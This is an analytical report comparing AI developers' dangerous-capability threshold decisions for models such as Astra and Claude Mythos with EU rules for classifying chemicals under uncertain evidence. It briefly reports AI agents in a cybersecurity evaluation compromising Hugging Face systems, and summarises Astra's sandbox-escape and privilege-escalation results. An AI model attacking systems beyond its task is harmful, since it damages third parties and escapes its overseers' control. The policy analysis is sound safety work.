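On August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, which it described as preliminary.

A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

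OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra could do either. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, while other work continued.

OpenAI separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident, and its test results were not the reason for the pause.

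On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

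This is strong evidence because the attacks worked. OpenAI still had to use judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert-led demonstrations OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, but at first it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

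### Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, September and November 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's tier. Anthropic again judged its model to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biology safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5.

It had repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In red-teaming, experts rated the help they received from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no one gave a 4. One of the three chemists gave a 0.

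Anthropic listed four disqualifying weaknesses for Mythos 5.1, although it considered the model modestly more capable than Mythos 5. Two were the same as before: few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. The others were that the model sometimes misrepresented published findings, and that it misjudged how much detail a laboratory plan needed. The red-teamers had used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the released one, which would make the released model look further below the threshold than it is. It said that this modestly reduced its confidence.

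Anthropic was also inconsistent about CB-1. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, it wrote that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed assessment, it wrote that this was difficult to say with full confidence and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. The protections are the same either way, but someone who reads only the summary will mistake a precautionary designation for a finding that the model has these capabilities.

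For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Teams worked on two 16-hour exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Anthropic reported, in passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the public version still had strong biology safeguards and that organisations could apply for access to the less restricted version.

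Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

| Model | Threshold in doubt | Developer's conclusion | Protections | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 for the first time | Novice trial too imprecise to settle the question |
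| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Safeguards for High | Novice trial of related models also inconclusive |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | Critical level, chemical to nuclear weapons | At first could not rule it out | Mitigations in this area | Further analysis put it below |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Critical levels, the same weapons and cyber | Below both; alert threshold met in cyber | Mitigations continued in both areas | Google added a lower tier in April 2026 |
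| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-2 | Below, but near the border | New biology classifiers, vetted access | Biology blocks cut by about 85% in August |
| Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cyber | Could not rule it out | Stricter controls, some internal work paused | Confirmed as Critical on September 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, September and November 2026 | CB-2 | Below | Strong biology safeguards, vetted access | Mowshowitz agreed about 5.2 |

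In every case the developer made the decision itself, though outside testers supplied some of the evidence. OpenAI moved ChatGPT agent to a higher risk tier, while Anthropic did not move Mythos 5. None of the companies attached a probability to its conclusion, so it is unclear which of the two had more doubt about its model. Deep Think and Astra are the clearest examples of a developer resolving its doubt, with opposite results.

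### Do some thresholds favour "not crossed"?

A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it could help a team design a weapon, test it, prepare it for use and spread it, all without a specialist the team would otherwise need. A developer needs evidence about every stage to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by finding one stage where the model falls short. This difference could push decisions towards "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

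If a weapon requires every stage, a stage that the model can't manage is a good reason to say that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The bias arises when the developer is unsure whether the model can manage a stage and assumes that it can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has six stages and the developer thinks the model has a 90% chance of being good enough at each. If the stages are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all six is about 53%. That is too low to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but far too high to rule it out. The true figure would probably be higher, because a model that is good at one stage is more likely to be good at the others.

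In biology, some of this doubt will always remain, because no responsible developer will build a weapon to see whether a model's plan works. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it counted its inability to test the model's biological designs before launch among the limitations that weighed against CB-2. But that inability was a gap in Anthropic's knowledge, not a weakness of the model. Under the rule Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, it would have been a reason for the higher tier.

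The two main weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos 5 are harder to dismiss, because new ideas and good strategic judgement are much of what a team would want from a world-leading specialist. The longer list for Mythos 5.1 is less reassuring. Among other problems, red-teamers had found that Mythos 5 invented citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but it sometimes misdescribed real papers, and Anthropic counted this as a disqualifying weakness. Both observations may be correct, but a developer that looks for remaining faults in each new model will probably always find some, so it needs to say in advance which faults would be too small to matter.

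The standard of proof seems to matter more than the wording of the threshold. CBRN-3 also described a demanding real-world result, but Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not show that the model was far enough below that threshold. If Anthropic had applied this 2025 rule to CB-2, Mythos 5 would have been in the higher tier, because a model "near the border" is not far enough below it. Astra's threshold includes attacks carried out from beginning to end, and OpenAI still found that the model had crossed it within a month. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software in a controlled setting, but there is no safe equivalent for a biological weapon. The bias is therefore likely to be worst where developers can't test the whole task and also require proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

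The best reply to the argument is that developers have taken precautions even when they judged a threshold "not crossed". Anthropic restricted biological research in Fable 5 without a CB-2 designation, and Google DeepMind kept its mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro even though the model had not met the alert threshold for biology. If the protections match the danger, the name of the tier may not matter much.

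This reply is persuasive about those releases, but it depends on the companies continuing to choose caution. Anthropic added the new classifiers although no CB-2 finding required it to, and it later cut the biology blocks by 85%. The cut may well have been right, since it was meant to let harmless work through. But the model's tier stayed the same through both changes, so outsiders could not tell from the tier how well the model was protected.

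### Tracked Capability Levels

A developer could make this kind of caution more predictable by writing down an intermediate level, with its own consequences, that a model can reach on partial evidence. Google took a step in this direction on April 17, 2026, by adding Tracked Capability Levels in some areas of its framework. The updated version of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) says these levels are meant to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

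A Tracked Capability Level describes an ability that matters in its own right, whereas an alert threshold only prompts a closer look at whether a model has reached a critical level. Google can therefore use a Tracked Capability Level to place a model in a tier above the baseline without showing that the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

This would only partly have solved Anthropic's problem with Mythos 5. Google's tracked level for biology sets a lower threshold of harm but still requires a judgement about what would happen in the real world. It also concerns groups with limited resources, while the doubt about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced teams. An intermediate level for that case might cover models that substantially speed up expert teams working on novel weapons. Mythos 5 would probably have reached that level, because Anthropic thought the model could likely accelerate such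 teams and materially increase their chances of success.

To answer Mowshowitz's objection, the level would also need a measurable trigger, such as the working time a model saves in a standard exercise. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, while teams using the weaker Claude Opus 5.5 would have needed 8.4 days without that model. A trigger at ten days would have separated the two models. But in the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5, an older model, the average estimate was 72.5 days. The tasks were different, so a developer would have to use the same exercise for every model for a fixed number of days to be a meaningful trigger.

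## How do chemical regulators weigh incomplete or conflicting evidence?

AI developers have mostly decided case by case how to interpret mixed test results. Chemical suppliers in the EU must follow the written procedure in Article 9 of *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the CLP Regulation. When suppliers compare the available information with the criteria for each hazard class, they must work out whether any unusual test method affects the comparison. They must also consider the forms in which people are likely to use the substance, because a metal that is harmless as a block may be dangerous as a fine dust.

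Comparing the evidence with the classification criteria is often simple. If a sound study shows that 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of the test animals, the substance belongs in Category 2 for acute toxicity by mouth. But when studies disagree, or the only study is of a related substance, the criteria can't be applied directly. The supplier must then make a weight-of-evidence determination, using expert judgement to consider all the relevant information together.

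The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) requires proposals for harmonised classification to include all relevant data, with a reason for anything left out (*How to submit a CLH dossier*, 2021). The submitter must check how reliable each study is and establish what the laboratory tested, which test guideline it followed and where it departed from that guideline. ECHA wants the effects at each dose reported in numbers where possible, not just in words like "slight". It also discourages the sentence "no treatment related effects were observed", because that could mean either that the animals stayed healthy or that they fell ill and the submitter decided the substance wasn't the cause.

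The submitter then compares the results with the criteria for the proposed category and for the categories above and below it. The submitter must compare the results with the criteria even when proposing not to classify. A similar requirement for AI developers would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed its decision.

### How much each kind of evidence counts

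Section 1.1.1 of Annex I to the CLP Regulation, available online as REACHOnline's *The role and application of expert judgement and weight of evidence determination*, sets out the weight-of-evidence rule. The evidence may include tests on cells, animal studies, results from similar substances, computer predictions, studies of exposed people, accident records and well-documented medical cases. Assessors consider positive and negative results together, giving weight to the quality and consistency of the data, so neither a supplier nor a campaigner can rely only on the studies that support their position. Several sources that are each too weak to settle the matter may together support a conclusion in either direction, as ECHA noted in an account of its work on the weedkiller glyphosate.

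Good human data generally take precedence over other data. But a study of exposed people may be too small to detect a rare effect, or may be unable to separate one chemical's effect from another's. So a well-conducted animal study that finds harm still counts when studies of people find none, and assessors must examine the statistical power of both. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Under the CLP rule, a result like that could not simply cancel worrying results from other tests.

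Good data may justify a lower classification if they raise doubts about whether an effect in animals is relevant to people. If there is scientific evidence that the mechanism behind the effect does not operate in people, the supplier should not classify the substance for that effect.

The rules slightly favour classification. Harmful effects in suitable animal studies normally justify it. According to REACHOnline's *Classification criteria for substances*, assessors of carcinogens generally need more complete information to lower their concern than to raise it. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 favoured caution much more strongly, since CLP requires some positive evidence even for Category 2.

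### Categories that grade the evidence

CLP's carcinogen categories depend on whether the evidence is "sufficient" or "limited", terms it takes from the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Human evidence is sufficient when studies establish that exposure causes cancer and researchers can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding occurs when something linked to the exposure, such as another chemical, is responsible for the disease. Human evidence is limited when studies find an association and a causal explanation is credible, but researchers can't rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence.

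Animal evidence normally counts as "sufficient" when a substance causes malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single good study may be enough if it finds tumours in both sexes, or if malignant tumours are unusual in their number, location, type or age of onset. Evidence that comes from only one experiment, or that shows only benign tumours, usually counts as "limited".

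A substance is normally placed in Category 1A if there is sufficient human evidence and in Category 1B if there is sufficient animal evidence, regardless of its potency. Limited evidence from either source can support Category 2, and limited evidence from both can sometimes justify Category 1B.

Labels show part of this grading. According to *Carcinogens, germ cell mutagens, reproductive toxicants* (2025), a summary by the French national research organisation CNRS, substances in Category 1B carry the same cancer warning as benzene, while those in Category 2 carry the milder "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer". CLP also grades the evidence that a chemical causes heritable mutations. Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA updates CLP guidance to include endocrine disruption* describes two evidence-based categories that CLP has added more recently for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with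 hormones.

IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have similar scales for carcinogens. The levels correspond roughly:

| CLP | IARC | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1A: known | Group 1: carcinogenic | Carcinogenic to humans |
| Category 1B: presumed | Group 2A: probably carcinogenic | Likely to be carcinogenic |
| Category 2: suspected | Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential |
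| No classification: data lacking or inconclusive | Group 3: not classifiable | Inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential |
| No classification: data conclusive but not sufficient | No separate group | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

The last two rows matter most for a model whose abilities are uncertain. The EPA uses one descriptor for a substance that seems unlikely to cause cancer and another for one that hasn't been studied well enough to tell. Under CLP, neither gets a cancer warning, and only the recorded reason differs.

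### Three reasons for not classifying

A supplier that classifies a substance in some hazard classes but not others must tell ECHA why. The law allows three reasons, listed in REACHOnline's *Obligation to notify the Agency*: lack of data, inconclusive data, or data that are "conclusive although insufficient for classification". The third reason means the data are good enough to show that the substance does not meet the criteria.

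The reason also affects whether a hazard class in a proposal for harmonised classification is opened for public consultation. If the submitter considers the data conclusive, it must be. If the data are lacking or inconclusive, the submitter can choose, and ECHA recommends opening the hazard class when the submitter wants the agency's Committee for Risk Assessment to evaluate it. Consultation may bring in studies that the submitter couldn't find. A submitter who records "data lacking" is presumed to have searched for data and assessed what was available.

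The committee used these distinctions in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of glyphosate* (2022). Glyphosate did not meet the criteria for flammable solids in the proper test. For oxidising solids, which can make other materials burn more fiercely, the only evidence was a negative result from an older type of test. The manufacturers argued that this was enough, but the committee recorded a lack of data because nobody had run either of the tests that the criteria require. It also changed the entry for self-reactive substances from "no classification" to "no classification due to lack of data". Glyphosate's label is the same whichever reason applies, but readers of the opinion can see which hazards still need a test.

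Anthropic counted an untested ability against a finding in the case of Mythos 5's biological designs. A developer would find this harder to do if it had to choose among these three reasons.

### Evidence from similar substances

Assessors can sometimes fill a data gap without a new test by read-across, which uses data on a similar substance. Grouping extends this to a family of substances, some of which have been tested. Assessors can also use a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, a model that predicts a property from a molecule's structure.

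In a decision on a company's testing proposal, ECHA set out two conditions for grouping substances under REACH, the EU's main law on chemical registration. They must be structurally similar, and the relevant property must be predictable by interpolation from those with data. For example, tests on molecules with four and eight carbon atoms might support a prediction about one with six.

In addition to structural similarity, ECHA wants a stated hypothesis about why the substances should behave alike, supported by evidence such as a common mechanism or a consistent pattern across the group. It prefers that the submitter justify the comparison separately for each property, since two substances may irritate the skin equally but affect the liver differently. The agency evaluates these arguments using its Read-Across Assessment Framework.

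The submitter may also have to correct the dose. In an invented example, 200 milligrams per kilogram of a tested substance kills half of the animals, which puts it in Category 3 for acute toxicity by mouth. If the untested substance's molecules are equally toxic but twice as heavy, the corresponding dose is 400 milligrams per kilogram. The untested substance then falls in Category 4, which has a milder warning.

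Anyone who submits a (Q)SAR prediction must show that the substance is within the model's applicability domain, the range of substances for which its predictions are valid. Some laboratory tests have a range of results that allow no prediction, and ECHA does not accept a result in that range as evidence that the substance needs no classification.

Under the carcinogen criteria, evidence from a similar substance can be enough to classify a substance that nobody has tested for cancer. The law's example is a family of benzidine-related dyes, which the body may turn into the same important breakdown products. Anthropic used comparison to clear Opus 4.8 rather than to classify it as dangerous. Under ECHA's approach, Anthropic would need to justify the comparison separately for each dangerous ability and, as part of that, explain why Opus 4.8 scored better on two of the risk tests.

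### The committee's opinion on glyphosate

Glyphosate already had a harmonised classification for serious eye damage and for toxicity to aquatic life. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden reviewed the evidence again and proposed not classifying it as a carcinogen. The committee agreed on 30 May 2022.

The committee had far more evidence on glyphosate than usual. In a letter defending the opinion, ECHA (2022) noted that most pesticides have one or two long-term cancer studies in animals. For glyphosate, the committee relied mainly on seven studies in rats and five in mice. Researchers typically feed different doses to several groups of about 50 animals of each sex for 18 months to two years, and compare them with an untreated group. Many rats and mice develop tumours by that age even untreated, so the committee had to decide which increases in tumours were due to glyphosate.

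Two statistical tests often gave different answers. Fisher's exact test compares one treated group with the untreated group. The Cochran-Armitage trend test looks for tumours becoming more common as the dose rises. Three of the findings show the problem:

| Tumours | Untreated | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Fisher's test | Trend test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, male rats, 1990 | 2 of 43 | 8 of 45 | 5 of 49 | 7 of 48 | Significant for benign tumours at the low dose only | Not significant |
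| Kidney, male mice, 1997 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | P = 0.495 | P = 0.0078 |
| Malignant lymphoma, male mice, 2009 | 0 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 5 of 51 | P = 0.056 | P = 0.0037 |

The rates of benign pancreatic tumours in the 1990 study were higher than the laboratory had previously recorded in untreated rats. But they did not rise steadily with the dose, the only malignant tumour was in the untreated group, and females showed no increase. Five of the other rat studies found no increase either. The committee attributed the tumours to chance.

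The kidney finding came from two tumours among 200 male mice. Both occurred in a group given more than 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day. That dose was high enough to slow the animals' growth, and the committee gave less weight to results at such doses. Two other mouse studies also found slightly more kidney tumours at the highest dose, one of them at a lower dose than the first study.

The lymphomas were harder to dismiss, because males at the highest dose tended to have more of them in four of the five mouse studies. The committee pointed out that the rates varied a lot and were mostly within the range for untreated mice, although it lacked adequate past records for some studies. Females of the main strain, which are usually more prone to lymphoma, showed no increase related to glyphosate. The studies that ran for a full two years also showed no significant increase, even though lymphoma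 becomes more common with age.

The committee gave biological relevance more weight than statistical significance. This is sensible when researchers have examined many tumour types in both sexes across a dozen studies, because some results will be significant by chance. ECHA's letter also cites an analysis by Crump and colleagues, who found more statistically significant decreases than increases in tumours as doses rose. One of the group had a consulting agreement with Monsanto, a glyphosate manufacturer.

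However, the committee repeatedly treated a non-significant result on Fisher's test as evidence against a finding, and such a result is weak evidence in groups of this size. If none of 50 untreated animals has a certain tumour, six of 50 treated animals must have it before the two-sided test gives a P value below 0.05. The test would usually miss a substance that caused the tumour in one animal in twenty. The trend test is better at detecting a gradual increase. The committee acknowledged that all five mouse studies had a positive trend in males for at least one tumour type, which suggested a potential concern at high doses.

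The human evidence also conflicted. The Agricultural Health Study followed 57,311 licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina and recorded 575 cases of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The heaviest users of glyphosate products developed it at 0.87 times the rate of non-users (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20).

Several other studies started with people who already had lymphoma and asked them about past exposure. In one Swedish study, 29 of 910 patients and 18 of 1,016 healthy people reported using glyphosate products. That gave an odds ratio of 2.02, where 1 would mean no association. Adjusting for other chemicals lowered the ratio to 1.51, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 2.94.

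People with cancer may try harder than healthy people to remember past exposures. Crump tested for this by checking the same studies' results for other exposures. If memory made no difference and those exposures were harmless, about half of the odds ratios should have been above 1. In three of the five studies that relied on memory, at least 90% were. In the latest results from the Agricultural Health Study, which had asked about pesticide use before people fell ill, 48% were. This pattern is good evidence of biased recall, though some of the other exposures may have caused lymphoma.

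The Agricultural Health Study was the committee's strongest human evidence, but about 37% of participants did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later pesticide use. Combining the studies did not resolve the conflict. Kabat and colleagues calculated a relative risk of 1.05 when they compared people who had ever used glyphosate products with people who hadn't, and 1.41 when they used the highest exposure levels and assumed a 20-year delay before cancer appeared.

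The committee then rejected carcinogen Category 1A because the human studies had not established causation, and Category 1B because the animal evidence was not sufficient. Its rejection of Category 2 is harder to follow. The committee had found weak associations in people and could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. That is close to the definition of limited evidence, which can support Category 2. The committee wrote that it could not establish causation, but that would exclude only Category 1A. Its better argument was that the results were inconsistent and that the largest and most reliable human study found no association with lymphoma. The decision therefore depended on how credible a causal explanation had to be, which the criteria do not specify.

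IARC had reached a different conclusion in 2015, when it put glyphosate in Group 2A. It considered the human evidence limited, the animal evidence sufficient and the evidence of damage to genetic material strong. ECHA says its definitions are similar to IARC's, but that IARC considers only public studies, while CLP also requires assessors to consider companies' unpublished ones. The committee counted nine rat and five mouse studies in its own assessment, compared with five and two in IARC's. IARC also preferred the trend test. The extra studies explain only part of the disagreement, because both bodies examined the 1990 rat study and interpreted its pancreatic tumours differently. The committee was also not persuaded that glyphosate damages genetic material in a way that causes cancer.

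### How much discretion do the experts have?

The Health and Environment Alliance, a campaign group, accused the EU assessors of dismissing tumours in 10 of 11 animal studies and of using unjustified statistics. It objected in particular to two-sided tests, which look for decreases in tumours as well as increases, arguing that a weedkiller would not be expected to prevent cancer. ECHA replied that the assessors had analysed every type of tumour in detail and had also published the results of one-sided tests. They relied on two-sided tests because the original study plans had specified them and because one-sided tests would have produced more false positives.

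This is a good answer to the charge that the assessors hid their choices. But another group of experts could have made different choices under the same rules, as IARC did under very similar definitions. According to the committee, IARC was the only one of several international and national bodies to conclude that glyphosate causes cancer. The other bodies' agreement is reassuring, but less so to the extent that they relied on the same company studies.

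Courts can limit some of this discretion. In 2016, France proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a Category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. The committee recommended Category 2 instead, and the European Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for certain powders. Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

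The titanium dioxide classification relied on a rat experiment known as the Heinrich study. The committee had to calculate whether the rats' lungs were overloaded with dust, which would make the tumours weak evidence about the substance itself. It used a standard density for the particles, but they tend to clump, and a loose clump takes up more space in the lung than the same mass of solid material. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* reports that the General Court found the committee had not properly considered this, which made the study too unreliable to support the classification.

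The Court of Justice held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. Judges could still annul the classification because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, by the campaign group foodwatch, called the judgment contradictory and warned that it could encourage more industry challenges. The distinction seems workable, but it limits judges to finding that experts overlooked something, which they can do only if the experts have explained their reasoning in enough detail.

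Regulators have also tried to make the judgements more uniform. A common method, which Klimisch and colleagues proposed in 1997, sorts studies into four groups: reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable because the report lacks detail. Assessors must state how reliable they consider each study, but the method tends to favour studies that follow official guidelines, and companies are more likely than universities to commission such studies.

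The assessors of glyphosate used similar grades, but a low grade did not automatically exclude a study from discussion. The four countries judged a 1981 rat study unacceptable because it was poorly reported and used low doses. The committee still discussed it because it was the only study to report an increase in one type of testicular tumour, and decided that glyphosate was not the cause. A rule excluding every low-graded study would have been easier to apply consistently, but it would have kept the committee from discussing that finding.

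Other methods deal with how experts combine studies. For new medicines, an international guideline allows companies to use weight of evidence to decide whether a two-year rat study is necessary. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* (2024) describes how experts from several organisations developed a common procedure for combining this evidence. Parts of chemical regulation are less standardised. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a lack of guidance on handling evidence about how a substance causes tumours in rodents. It said this leads companies to run extensive animal studies in advance, because they can't tell how much evidence regulators will want.

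## What tier does a chemical get when data are missing?

Under CLP, regulators generally don't treat an untested chemical as dangerous. If there are no data on whether a solvent causes cancer, the supplier leaves it unclassified for cancer and prints no cancer warning. The supplier reports the lack of data to ECHA, but the label doesn't mention it.

Other chemical rules presume danger, including German rules on water pollution and an international guideline on impurities in medicines. They differ in what triggers the presumption and in what a company must show to lift it.

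### Why CLP leaves unknown hazards unclassified

The CLP Regulation requires suppliers to find and evaluate existing information, but it does not require them to produce new toxicity data to classify a substance. It allows animal tests only when no alternative would give adequate data. For physical hazards such as flammability, however, a supplier without adequate information must run a test. A flammability test is quick and harms no animals, unlike a long-term cancer study.

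Blanket warnings would also be uninformative. Few chemicals have had a full cancer study, so a default cancer warning would appear on most drums, and workers couldn't tell benzene from a solvent that nobody had studied. This is a good reason not to use the same warning for both, but workers could still be told that data are missing. CLP requires this in one case. When an ingredient of unknown acute toxicity makes up 1% or more of a mixture, the safety data sheet must give the percentage.

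CLP also contains a small presumption of danger. Some substances dissolve so poorly that short tests on fish show no harm, but they break down slowly and tend to build up in living things. Suppliers must put them in the lowest category for long-term danger to aquatic life unless evidence shows this is unnecessary, such as a long-term test that finds no toxicity up to the limit of solubility. Missing data alone would not trigger this classification.

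### Testing duties under REACH

REACH is meant to fill many of the gaps that CLP leaves. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with ECHA before selling it in the EU. Larger quantities require more data.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of the data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Mutations in bacteria, skin allergy, acute toxicity by mouth, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
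| 10 or more | A 28-day study in animals, screening for effects on reproduction, acute toxicity to fish |
| 100 or more | A 90-day study in animals, effects on the developing foetus |
| 1,000 or more | A larger reproduction study, effects on the foetus in a second species |

REACH does not automatically require a cancer study, even at 1,000 tonnes. ECHA can require one if people's exposure is widespread or long-term and there is a warning sign, such as precancerous changes in a shorter study. So a company can meet all its duties under REACH and still sell thousands of tonnes of a chemical that nobody has tested for cancer.

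Companies can also avoid some of the listed tests by using read-across or by arguing that a test is unnecessary. ECHA has repeatedly found registrations with missing data or weak arguments for skipping a test. Many older substances in the lowest band needed only physical and chemical data, because nothing suggested they were a particular concern.

CLP's default is easier to defend alongside REACH's duty to test than alone. An AI developer that adopted the default without such a duty could keep a model in the lower tier by not testing it.

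### Germany's water-hazard classes

Germany makes the opposite assumption about substances that could leak from tanks, pipelines and other industrial facilities. The federal government's ordinance, *Verordnung über Anlagen zum Umgang mit wassergefährdenden Stoffen* (2017), has three water-hazard classes and puts a substance in class 3, highly hazardous to water, until someone has classified it. The main exceptions are materials with their own rules, such as food, animal feed and manure. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says in its public database that the rule is a precaution.

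The class determines how much an operator must spend on preventing leaks. For example, an operator can keep up to 1,000 litres of a class 1 substance above ground without a basin to catch spills, as long as the floor is suitable. This exemption doesn't cover unclassified substances.

To place a substance in a lower class, the operator adds up points for its known hazards and for missing data. Four points or fewer put it in class 1, five to eight in class 2, and nine or more in class 3. Missing data on acute toxicity to mammals add four "precaution points", and missing data on danger to aquatic life add eight.

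| Data available | Points | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 |
| Favourable for mammals, none for aquatic life | 8 | 2 |
| Favourable for aquatic life, none for mammals | 4 | 1 |
| Favourable for both | 0 | 1, or not hazardous if it meets further criteria |

The operator can therefore lower the class one step at a time, and knows in advance how much each missing piece of data costs.

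A substance doesn't lose its precaution points because of a poor test. *WGK-Einstufung von Stoffen und Gemischen nach AwSV* (Dieter, 2017), a presentation for the environment agency, describes a substance with a water solubility of 360 micrograms per litre. A laboratory reported no toxicity to fish at that limit, but it measured no more than 145 micrograms per litre in the water, so the fish had never been exposed to the higher concentrations. The agency could not exclude high toxicity, and the substance kept all eight precaution points. Similarly, a capability test with weak elicitation cannot exclude a dangerous capability.

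The German presumption also doesn't extend to cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction once the operator has the basic data. Under the point system, evidence that a substance causes cancer adds nine points, which is enough on its own for class 3, but a lack of evidence adds no points. So for these hazards, the German default is the same as CLP's.

### Waste of unknown composition

EU waste law often provides two codes for the same type of waste, one for hazardous versions and one for non-hazardous ones. For example, brake pads with asbestos have a different code from brake pads without it. Lawyers call these mirror codes, and choosing between them can be difficult when the waste is a mixture of whatever people have thrown away.

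Italian prosecutors accused landfill managers, waste companies and laboratories of using incomplete chemical analyses to give mixed waste a non-hazardous code. Italian lawyers and courts had been arguing for about ten years over how to choose between mirror codes, according to the London barristers' chambers 11KBW. Some held that such waste was hazardous until its holder proved otherwise. Others objected that nobody can prove that a load of waste contains no hazardous substance, so holders would always have to classify it as hazardous.

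The European Court of Justice adopted neither view in full in *Criminal proceedings against Alfonso Verlezza* (2019). It rejected a general presumption that the holder must rebut. The holder must look for hazardous substances that "may reasonably be found" in the waste, but does not have to show that every hazardous substance is absent. The holder can use information about how the waste arose, existing databases, or chemical analysis of representative samples.

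The presumption applies only after this work. A holder that has assessed the waste as fully as the circumstances allow, and still cannot in practice determine whether it is hazardous, must classify it as hazardous. The court added that the holder's own conduct must not be what makes this determination impossible. A company that throws away its production records or takes too few samples remains in breach of its duty to investigate.

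The Verlezza reasoning differs from the German water rules, which let an operator accept class 3 without investigating. Under Verlezza, an AI developer would have a poor case if it was unsure about a model only because it had allowed three days for testing. It might be right to choose the higher tier, but it would still have to explain why its tests were so short.

EU chemicals law and waste law are both based on the precautionary principle (Alaranta and Miettinen, 2022), but they treat unresolved doubt differently. The Advocate General advising the court in the Verlezza case noted that the same material can be hazardous as waste and non-hazardous as a product, or the reverse, because the two sets of rules are not fully aligned. The precautionary principle therefore doesn't settle what the default should be. Legislators still have to decide who must investigate, how thoroughly, and what happens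 if the investigation fails.

### Samples and fireworks in transport

A chemist who has made a new substance may need to send it to a laboratory to find out how dangerous it is. A ban on transporting untested substances would prevent these tests. Under the United Nations model rules for transporting dangerous goods, the sender assigns a provisional hazard class based on what is known. The sender must use the most severe packing group possible for the shipping name, which means the strongest packaging, and mark the package as a sample.

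Because the provisional class may be wrong, the rules also limit the possible harm. A package can contain no more than 2.5 kilograms of the substance and no other goods. The exemption does not cover substances that the sender thinks may be explosive, infectious or radioactive.

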